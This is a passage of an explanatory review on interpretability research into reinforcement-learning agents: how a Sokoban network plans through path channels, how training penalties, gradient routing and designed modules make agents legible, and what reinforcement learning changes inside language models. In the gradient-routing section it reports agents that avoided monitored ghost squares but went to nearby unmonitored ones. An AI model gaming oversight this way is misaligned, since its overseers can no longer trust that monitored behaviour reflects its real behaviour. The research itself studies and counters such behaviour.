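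The first two scores are the least surprising, because these channels come just before the output. They show where the network stores its next move but not how it chose that move. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. They still scored much higher than the earlier probe for the agent's movements (20.7%), while the box channels scored only slightly higher than the earlier probe for boxes (82.5%). Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had given some of their weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

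There are two reasons the agent has twenty box channels for only four directions. A kernel can pass information only one square at a time, so having similar channels in several layers lets a path grow by several squares before each move. The channels also cover different time spans, with some representing roughly the next ten moves and others representing moves 10 to 50 steps away.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will soon go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and keeps the short-term "down" channel off, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the first box has gone, the "right" signal disappears and the stored push passes into the short-term "down" channel.

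### From the board to a move

Because single channels have meanings, the kernels between them can be read as rules. The following small board shows how the rules work together:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | agent | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | floor | target | floor |
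| **5** | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The box needs two pushes down and two to the right. It can go down column B and then along row 4, or along row 2 and then down column D. Any other order would take it into the wall at C3.

The network starts paths at both ends. Kernels that respond to boxes activate the "down" and "right" channels at B2. Kernels that respond to targets activate "right" at C4 and "down" at D3, the two squares from which one push in that direction would put the box on the target. Paths also start in directions that are no use here. Taufeeque and colleagues could read these rules from the weights because the first stages of the network are linear. They multiplied the stages together to get a single 9 by 9 kernel from the picture of the board to each gate.

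The paths then grow. A box pushed down from B2 lands on B3, and a kernel passes activity in the "down" channel from B2 to B3. Another kernel works backward, spreading activity in the "right" channel from C4 to B4, because a box at C4 may have come from B4. The researchers call these plan-extension kernels. Some of them handle turns, so "down" at B3 also activates "right" at B4, where the path from the box meets the path from the target. The other route develops in the same way. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path is likely to turn only when it can't continue. Together, the kernels encode where each push would move a box, which means the network has learned part of a model of the game that its designers didn't give it.

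The paths stop where signals from targets and boxes subtract activity. Without these signals, the "right" path would continue from C4 to D4, as if to push the box off the target again, and the "down" path would extend backward from B2 to B1, behind the box. Walls have a similar effect.

The plan-extension kernels also prune paths that fail. Suppose there were a second wall at D2. The path going right from B2 would reach C2 and then meet the wall, where the "right" channel would become negative. The kernels pass on negative activity just as they pass on positive activity, so it would spread back to C2 and B2 and erase the path, leaving the route down column B.

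Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level of 20 by 20 squares in which the network first explored a dead end. When they forced the negative activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the intervention at moments in 512 levels when a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, including competition between routes.

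This competition selects one of the two routes on the small board. Both "down" and "right" are active at B2, and short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains active. In a real level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within about two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

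Finally, the network turns the box's path into steps for the agent. To push the box down from B2, the agent must move down from B1. A kernel therefore copies the "down" path for the box into a "down" channel for the agent, one square higher. The agent channels also have plan-extension kernels, which connect A1, where the agent is standing, to B1. The local next-action channels pick out the direction planned for the agent's square, in this case right. The pooled channels spread this direction across the board, and the last layers convert it into a move. After each move, kernels that detect the agent and the boxes erase the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

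### Predictions from the explanation

The account above suggests that the agent usually takes the shortest route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner and the completed path then suppresses its rivals, not because the agent compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The penalty for each step may well explain why training favoured this mechanism, but the channels do not represent the penalty.

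This result bears on whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing possible plans by their value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this way. In 2025 they argued that a path's activation strength works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the strongest path wins. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for competition between partial plans is strong, but it is more debatable whether activation strength counts as a value, because it ignores a cost that the training score included.

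The explanation also helped to repair a failure. The network had trained only on small boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example, suppose each extension multiplies the activity by 0.9. After 10 squares, 35% of the activity remains, and after 30 squares only 4%. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.08, so the activity no longer fades, and the limits on the gates stop it from growing indefinitely.

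Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's state by 1.2. They also had to replace the last layers, which accepted only boards of the original size, with a small linear readout. The network then solved the level with the dead end at 40 by 40, compared with 20 by 20 before, and zigzag corridors up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the detailed results show that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

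This strongly supports the idea that paths grow through repeated extension. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that maintain the state, which suggests that the path channels are not the only ones involved.

To test whether the structure was an accident of one training run, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. To avoid inspecting every channel by hand again, they labelled a channel automatically if it predicted a particular future move well enough. This found between 28 and 36 box and agent channels in each new network. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extended paths in both directions, and the directions generally suppressed each other. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones on the original network, and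 the replication repeated the labelling and the analysis of the weights but not the lesions and interventions. The results are still good evidence that training reliably finds this kind of solution.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial account. They can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. They also found that slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, could change the plan the agent chose for no apparent reason.

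The labels also leave out much of what the channels do. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels, which nobody could interpret. The combined channels make up almost half of the path channels, yet they were only slightly more predictable than the unlabelled ones. These figures probably understate how good the labels are, because the prediction used simple yes-or-no features and could not capture a path that grew gradually or that the network later abandoned.

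The clean rules for extending paths are averages over many kernels. Of the individual kernels for one direction, many matched the ideal pattern but most did not, often because the pattern was shifted or included an extra square. The account also largely leaves out the memory carried over in c′. Replacing that memory with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, so it matters in a fair number of levels.

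Several things made this agent easier to explain than most. The network has the same shape as the board, so researchers could lay a channel over a level and see what it marked. The agent had only one task and could see the whole board. Its behaviour had already suggested planning, so the researchers knew to look for future moves. They would have far fewer clues with an agent whose activations have no natural position, or whose task nobody can divide into such simple steps. Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, and in an agent of the original design that played a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has shown that those agents build their plans with the same kernels.

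### Related work in 2026

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per move. Among their largest agents, those with two layers solved 98.5% of test levels and those with four solved 98.7%. The best two-layer agents trained without the ability to carry information between moves solved only 53%. Using probes like those of Bush and colleagues, the researchers found that the four-layer agent began with a more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. A shallow network can apparently spread its planning over several moves, at least when the early moves are safe. This part of the study relied on probes, so it doesn't show whether path channels were responsible.

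*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined an agent without a map-like network, which had to discover which shapes belonged in which buckets by trying a bucket and switching if it was wrong. There were only two possible rules. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, found features that matched the hidden rule and particular actions. This evidence came from matching features to behaviour, so it is weaker than the evidence from interventions on the Sokoban agent.

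AI systems can now do part of this research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans and how these guided its behaviour. They withheld the results of Bush and colleagues, which they had divided into 11 findings, and switched off web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings, though the models may have seen the 2025 paper in their training data. The agents were better at finding representations with probes than at intervening on them or explaining how plans formed, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. One of the original authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals for research beyond the paper, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on details that would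 reveal little about how the network plans.

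## Can agents be trained so that their modules are easier to interpret?

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand to explain one Sokoban agent, which was easier because the network had the same shape as the board. Researchers can make an agent's modules easier to see by changing how it is trained. They can penalise connections, restrict which parts learn from which experiences, or lay out the modules before training. However, the resulting agent may work differently from one trained in the ordinary way.

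### Charging for long connections

The order of the units in an ordinary layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the network's outputs and the usual penalties on its weights stay the same. Units that work together can therefore be anywhere in their layers, and a drawing of the network may look tangled even if it contains separate parts.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each unit a position and charged for long connections, because long nerve fibres cost a brain energy and space. Training then minimises:

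total loss = error on the task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the length of their connection, and λ sets the price of connections relative to errors. (There is also a small charge for the constants that units add to their inputs.) If all connections had the same length, this would be the L1 penalty described earlier, which reduces the number of connections but doesn't care where they are.

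Small changes to the weights may never remove a useful long connection, because the network would perform worse while another unit took over its function. The program therefore periodically swaps the positions of two units in the same layer if this lowers the total loss.

One network had to calculate two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two halves with no visible links between them. Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits, for example, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula grew about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

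Even when modules are clearly separated, their functions can be hard to identify. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. It formed three branches that seemed to handle separate subtasks, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters who decide each answer together.

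The idea also works in recurrent networks. Soligo and colleagues report that Achterberg and colleagues (2023) penalised connection length in one, and its units formed clusters. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) found that the connections in these networks are easy to interpret if you know the spatial constraints.

### A module for each axis of movement

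Soligo and colleagues applied the method to policy networks trained by reinforcement learning, in three small grid worlds:

- **Obstacles:** reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles.
- **Obstacles in 3D:** do the same on a grid of 3 by 3 by 2 cells.
- **Keys:** go to the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid.

The agent received the coordinates of each object relative to itself. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, so its average return equalled its success rate. An episode lasted at most 100 steps and ended early if the agent hit an obstacle or reached the wrong key. The policy network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

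The penalty was:

λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − 0.95)|wᵢⱼ| + 1)

The logarithm makes the penalty lower for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. Leaving distance aside, the penalty is 2 × log 2, or 1.39, for two weights of 1, and log 3, or 1.10, for a single weight of 2. Under the L1 penalty, both would be 2. Subtracting 0.95 makes distance matter more. Connections between neighbouring layers were between 1 and 1.41 long, so without the subtraction the penalty for the longest would be at most 1.41 times that for the shortest at the same weight. With it, the ratio is about nine for small weights.

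Training had four parts:

1. Train without the penalty, then phase it in between 20% and 30% of the way through.
2. At regular intervals, take the ten most strongly connected units in each layer and swap each with whichever unit in its layer lowers the cost most.
3. Remove all weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer.
4. Train the remaining network further without the penalty, to recover some of the lost performance.

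The inputs and actions could also change places. The horizontal coordinates of objects ended up near the actions for moving left and right, and the vertical coordinates near those for moving up and down. As Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty, the later layers separated first, and eventually each axis of movement had its own module. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, because neither could steer towards that key without it.

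This division is less surprising because the inputs already listed each axis separately. An agent that saw only an image of the grid would first have to extract the coordinates.

### Finding the modules automatically

The standard Louvain algorithm often cut these modules into pieces. Units in a layered network connect only to neighbouring layers, so a module that runs from input to output has fewer internal connections than the algorithm is designed for. Inputs that feed many units also tended to make the algorithm group parts of different modules together.

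Soligo and colleagues therefore added two scores. The isolation of a module C is:

I(C) = (weight inside C) / (weight inside C + weight crossing its boundary)

where "weight" means the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has an isolation of 3/4. The score for a whole division is the average over its modules. A single group containing everything would score a perfect 1, so they set its score to 0.

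The other score, alignment, compares a division based on weights with one based on correlations in activity. It is 1 if the two are identical and about 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance.

The adapted algorithm first groups all units except the inputs, then adds each input to the group it is most strongly connected to. It does this once with the weights and once with the correlations. Then it merges neighbouring groups in the weight-based division as long as doing so raises the sum of isolation and alignment.

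At the strongest penalty in the comparison, the adapted algorithm achieved an average isolation of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the standard algorithm, and an average alignment of 0.83, compared with 0.38. Some improvement was inevitable, because the adapted algorithm chooses mergers that raise these scores. Its rise in alignment from 0.24 at the weakest penalty to 0.83 at the strongest is more informative, because it shows that the penalty made the wiring a much better guide to which units were active together.

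### Disabling and reversing the modules

To test what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50, then ran 10,000 episodes. These are the results for two agents in the key task:

| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| | Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
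| | Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| | Up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| | Left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

In the agent with the strong penalty, disabling one module cut up/down moves by 95%. The other agent's modules were less independent. With its left/right module disabled, it still made more than a quarter of its moves to the left or right.

The test is better at showing which actions belong to a module than what the module computes. Each module included the outputs for its own moves, and a value as extreme as −50 would probably suppress those moves whatever the module normally did. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations may be more informative than changing parameters, especially in larger networks.

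Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module was more harmful than disabling the module. In the 3D task, disabling a module reduced the agent's success rate from 77% to between 40% and 53%, while reversing one reduced it to between 9% and 39%. Disabling a module mostly stopped the agent from moving along an axis, whereas reversing one made it move the wrong way.

When one module was disabled, the proportion of actions that ended in failure did not rise, and Soligo and colleagues conclude from this that the remaining modules still made sound decisions. But the agents also took many more actions per episode. Disabling the forward/backward module in the 3D task raised this number about tenfold, and the proportion of episodes without success rose from 23% to 60%. A low failure rate per action is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the agent was working well.

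### What the modules cost

At the penalty where modules first appeared, returns were 11.4% lower in the obstacle task, 12.5% lower in its 3D version and 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had about 89 to 97% fewer parameters, so they would need less compute to run.

The penalty also changed how the agents solved the task. In the obstacle tasks, the modules became fully independent only under a strong penalty, and by then the networks were relying more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles. When Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty further, the networks ignored everything but the goal.

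A simpler diagram can still expose a flaw. Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent only needed to move along one axis, and it developed a single module. One of the strongest connections came from the position of the opponent's paddle. This was a good clue to where the ball was because the opponent always followed the ball, but the agent could fail against an opponent that played differently. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) had found the same weakness in agents of another design. When Soligo and colleagues withheld the opponent's position during training, the new agents could still win every point.

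Distance may not be essential for modules to form. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained a network on five arithmetic tasks with a penalty that favours fewer connections. Silencing the weights one at a time revealed groups that served particular tasks, and each group kept much of the network's accuracy on its own tasks when the other weights were removed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) obtained modules with a penalty inspired by noise in neurons, and notes that ordinary training tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular.

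### Making groups of units compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the weights free and controlled how the network used its units. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest overall activity stayed on. Training minimised the usual error plus a multiple of:

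(average entropy of the choice for one image) − (entropy of the average choice)

The first term is small when each image clearly favours one group. By itself it would allow the same group to win for every image, so the second term rewards the network for using all four groups equally often. Neither term uses the images' labels.

On photographs from 100 classes, the network was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. The winning group gave about 0.94 of a possible 2 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.05 bits in the ordinary network. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance.

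The lesions were less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often for it, then removed one group at a time. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Layer | Network | Group's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Competing groups | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
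| Third | Competing groups | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

Competition clearly made the groups more specialised in the third layer. In the second layer, they were hardly more specialised than in an ordinary network, although the winning group revealed far more about the class. The groups could work alone only if they had competed throughout training. When all four stayed active during training, their activity still became specialised, but the network performed poorly with only the winning group switched on. These networks were classifiers that learned from correct answers, so we don't yet know whether competition would divide an agent's behaviour as neatly.

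### Choosing where each behaviour is learned

Gradient routing gives researchers more control over which parts of a network learn from each piece of data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let every part of the network help produce the output. During backpropagation, they multiplied the adjustment signal by 1 where they wanted a piece of data to change the network and by 0 where they did not.

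Cloud and colleagues tested this on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the training program could detect which of the two it had reached in only some episodes. The policy network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a small network that set how much each contributed. When the program detected that the agent had reached the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the episode. When it detected that the agent had reached the ghost, only the ghost expert learned. In all other episodes, both could learn. After training, they used only the diamond expert.

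With labels for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The comparison agents that lost a point for reaching a labelled ghost learned to avoid labelled ghosts but go to nearby unlabelled ones. They could do this because their input included whether each square was monitored.

A few labels were enough, apparently because an expert that had begun to specialise was already contributing in similar unlabelled episodes, so training pushed the other expert less strongly towards the same behaviour. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. But they had to decide in advance which behaviours to separate, and the results were sensitive to which data they routed and where. The method also requires the agent to still behave sensibly after losing a module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes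 the grid experiment as a toy setting and extends the method to reinforcement learning in networks with 8 billion parameters.

### Designing the modules in advance

Researchers can also build the modules themselves and let the agent learn only what happens inside them. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024, *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*) did this for a task that monkeys had learned in earlier experiments. A target appeared on the ground one to four metres away for 0.3 seconds, and the agent had to steer to the remembered place and stop within 65 centimetres of it. There were no landmarks, so the agent had to estimate its position from its own commands and a noisy sense of its speed.

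The simpler agents used one recurrent network for everything, while the modular agents had a recurrent part followed by a part without memory. Estimating a position requires combining information over time, so only the recurrent part could do it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. They gave the agent's latest action only to the critic's second part, so the first part could not accurately calculate the value of that action.

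Agents with modular critics learned faster and more consistently. The fully modular agent also coped better when the researchers changed how strongly the joystick affected its speed, or pushed it off course at random, although it had never trained under these conditions.

Even here, the design fixed only part of each module's function. The researchers could not ensure that the policy network chose its actions only in the second part, because the recurrent part might help choose them. The recurrent part also passes on its position estimate, so a probe could find the estimate in both parts. The architecture shows where the agent can calculate its position, but researchers still have to find out how it does so and what else the same units do.

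### Networks that experiment on themselves

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) proposes that a network should lesion its own parts, record what happens and learn to predict the effects of lesions it has not tried. He tested this on an artificial system of 24 parts whose roles he had built in. Some pairs were redundant, and others were complementary, meaning that both parts had to be intact for either to contribute. The program, which could not see these roles, measured how much the output changed after each of the 24 single lesions, 56 of the 276 possible double lesions and a few replacements of one part by another.

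The interaction between parts i and j resembles the measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag used, but it starts from the damage that lesions do:

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

where C is the change that a lesion causes. The signs are therefore reversed: J is positive for redundant parts and negative for complementary ones.

The program detected redundancy well. It gave the correct sign of J for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, three in each of 20 versions of the system, and identified most of the parts that another part could replace. For complementary pairs, it got the sign right only 18% of the time, and its ranking of likely pairs was hardly better than one based on single lesions. This is a serious gap for studying modules, because their units often have to work together.

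In a later test, raising the number of double lesions from 4 to 56 more than halved the program's prediction error on untried pairs. But when the program used its predictions to choose which parts to switch off, it did not do significantly better than adding up the effects of the single lesions. In an image classifier, using the predictions to choose repairs was no better than trying the same number of repairs directly.

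These tests showed less than the method's name implies. A separate statistical model, trained on the results of the lesions, made the predictions, so the artificial system did not itself learn to represent its own parts. Tomaszewski tested something closer to an automated lesion study, which could still be useful for large networks where nobody can test every pair.

### Does a legible agent explain an ordinary one?

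An agent trained to have clear modules may be a poor guide to ordinary agents. Soligo and colleagues' agents learned to ignore obstacles as the penalty rose, so explaining how they moved would reveal little about how an ordinary agent avoids collisions. Language models show a similar gap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights in models trained with most weights forced to zero. It found them for up to 20–30% of the remaining weights with a large effect, but for only 0–3% in ordinary models.

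One reply is that developers could use the legible agent itself, and so would not need to explain the ordinary one. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much return the legible agent loses. A loss of 0.8% may be acceptable, but a loss of 12% often won't be. Modular agents don't always perform worse, however. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do, and gave each action its own group of units. These agents did better than comparable layered networks on two control tasks and equally well on a third.

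Researchers may also be able to connect sparse networks to ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that the parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse language models than in ordinary ones with similar overall performance. It also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. A mix of layers from the two models could then still predict text well. Researchers could in principle use such bridges to form a hypothesis in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one. Nobody seems to have done this yet for an agent like the one Soligo and colleagues studied.

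Training for simple diagrams may also produce networks that only look simple. Suppose a signal passes through a short connection with a penalty of 1 per unit of weight, then a long one with a penalty of 9. If both weights are 1, the total penalty is 10. If the weights are 3 and 1/3, the total is 3 + 3 = 6, and in a network whose units pass on positive signals unchanged, the output is the same. The penalty therefore favours the version in which the long connection looks three times weaker, although it matters just as much. Measuring isolation from the weights would then overestimate how separate the modules are.

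In one version of the agents that Ramavarapu and colleagues trained, a learning rule encouraged activity to stay within each group. The rule did not apply to the connections that carried the policy, which ran from a central group to all the others. Even if such a network has clear groups, the important decisions may not happen within them.

The best check is to look for the function outside the module as well as inside it. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train a network that compressed images of handwritten digits, storing 0 to 4 in one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 in the other. They then trained a new network to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 but gave almost the same blurred image for every 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about those digits. For an agent, researchers can disable the supposed module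 and see whether the behaviour continues, as it partly did in the weakly penalised agent that still moved left and right.

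## Do the same methods work on language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Language models are far larger than the agents described so far, but researchers can still record their activations, probe them and lesion their parts. It is harder to tell which stage of training produced a module, because a language model learns to predict text before it learns by trial and error. If researchers find a module for arithmetic in the finished model, reinforcement learning may have built it, made the model rely on it more, or left it as it was.

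Distinguishing these cases requires a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. That copy often isn't a pure text predictor, because developers may already have trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In that case, comparing the two models shows only what reinforcement learning changed.

### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain, and Han and colleagues wanted to know whether language models are divided in a similar way.

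Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that were almost identical but had different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Researchers could test one neuron at a time by counterfactual replacement, giving it its activation from the other prompt and seeing how far the model's preference shifted from 101 to 102. But these models have more than a million neurons each. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

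attribution of neuron i = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × sᵢ

Here aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and sᵢ is the slope of the model's preference for 101 over 102. For example, activations of 3 and 1 with a slope of 0.2 give an attribution of 0.4. Like counterfactual replacement, the method misses any neuron that is equally active on both prompts. The estimate assumes that the preference changes in a straight line between the two activations, so researchers need to check it with real lesions.

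For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared only about 23% of their selected neurons, and two in different domains shared about 6%.

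They then lesioned the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, using counterfactual replacement. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points if they were not:

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
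| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which had the most tasks and so supplied 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so a model might use the same neurons for them merely because their prompts are alike. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. If the prompts or the method had produced the four groups, GPT-2 should have had them too. Instead, its neurons separated the language tasks from the reasoning tasks but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

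GPT-2 is an imperfect control because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair, which left little for attribution patching to measure. A more direct check used a separate language network to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. These similarities recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons did.

The researchers chose the tasks and domains in advance, so the model could also be divided in other ways. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by their overlap mostly recovered the four domains, but they had set it to form four groups, and it could only group the tasks they had chosen. Several of these were close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. None of the tasks was designed to test long-term planning, for example, so the researchers could have missed a planning module.

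The groups of neurons also had no clear boundary. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

The experiment gives no evidence that reinforcement learning created these groups, because Han and colleagues studied only finished models. They attribute the groups to learning to predict text. This explanation is plausible, since they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning left most internal mechanisms in place, but they did not test it.

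### Following features through training

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saved over 600 steps of training on maths problems. The main algorithm was GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question.

They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few features. If they had trained a separate autoencoder for each copy, feature 50 in one would have had nothing to do with feature 50 in the next. They therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the copies, kept it fixed, and calculated for each feature:

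drift = (average activation in the last copy) − (average activation in the first copy)

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed much, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting words.

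The model earned its reward only if it gave the correct answer inside a required marker. Du and colleagues measured the two requirements separately. They also added the strengthened features to the original model's activations:

| Model | Correct and marked | Correct, marked or not | Marked, correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
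| Original with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model learning to mark answers it could already work out. Longer training also improved the answers themselves. After 2,000 further steps, the model got 40.8% of answers right regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same test.

Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original, so the trained model must also have learned to sustain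 them. Removing features gave clear results only in the smallest model, not in those with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The autoencoder failed to reproduce about half of the variation in the activations, so it would not have shown any change in that half. The drift was also measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Other comparisons also suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in the reasoning for maths problems and trained probes to detect them from the activations of a billion-parameter model. Across 13 copies of the model, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no clear improvement. However, the model's accuracy on its first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and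 a gain that small might not show up in the probes' scores.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), small models that learned tic-tac-toe through GRPO had the same information about the game before and after training, but training changed which features dominated their middle layers.

The useful changes from reinforcement learning may affect only a few words. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after training. When the trained model chose about 4% of the tokens and the original model wrote the rest, they recovered 90.5% of the gain. Researchers who average activations over whole answers could easily miss what happens at those few tokens.

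### Simple changes to the weights, widespread effects

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from the trained ones. They approximated the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, by its largest rank-1 part:

ΔW ≈ σuvᵀ

where σ is a number and u and v are lists of numbers. A change of this form responds to one pattern in the matrix's inputs (v) and adds one pattern to its outputs (u). Cai and colleagues rescaled these parts to match the size of the full change and added them to the original model. On average, the result was 99.17% as accurate as the fully trained model. Models trained on example answers needed many more patterns per matrix.

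The 99.17% is a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. If reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 69.3% and have 93% of the improvement. The model before reinforcement learning would already have 86% of the final accuracy. The result also doesn't locate a module, since a model has many matrices, each with its own pair of patterns.

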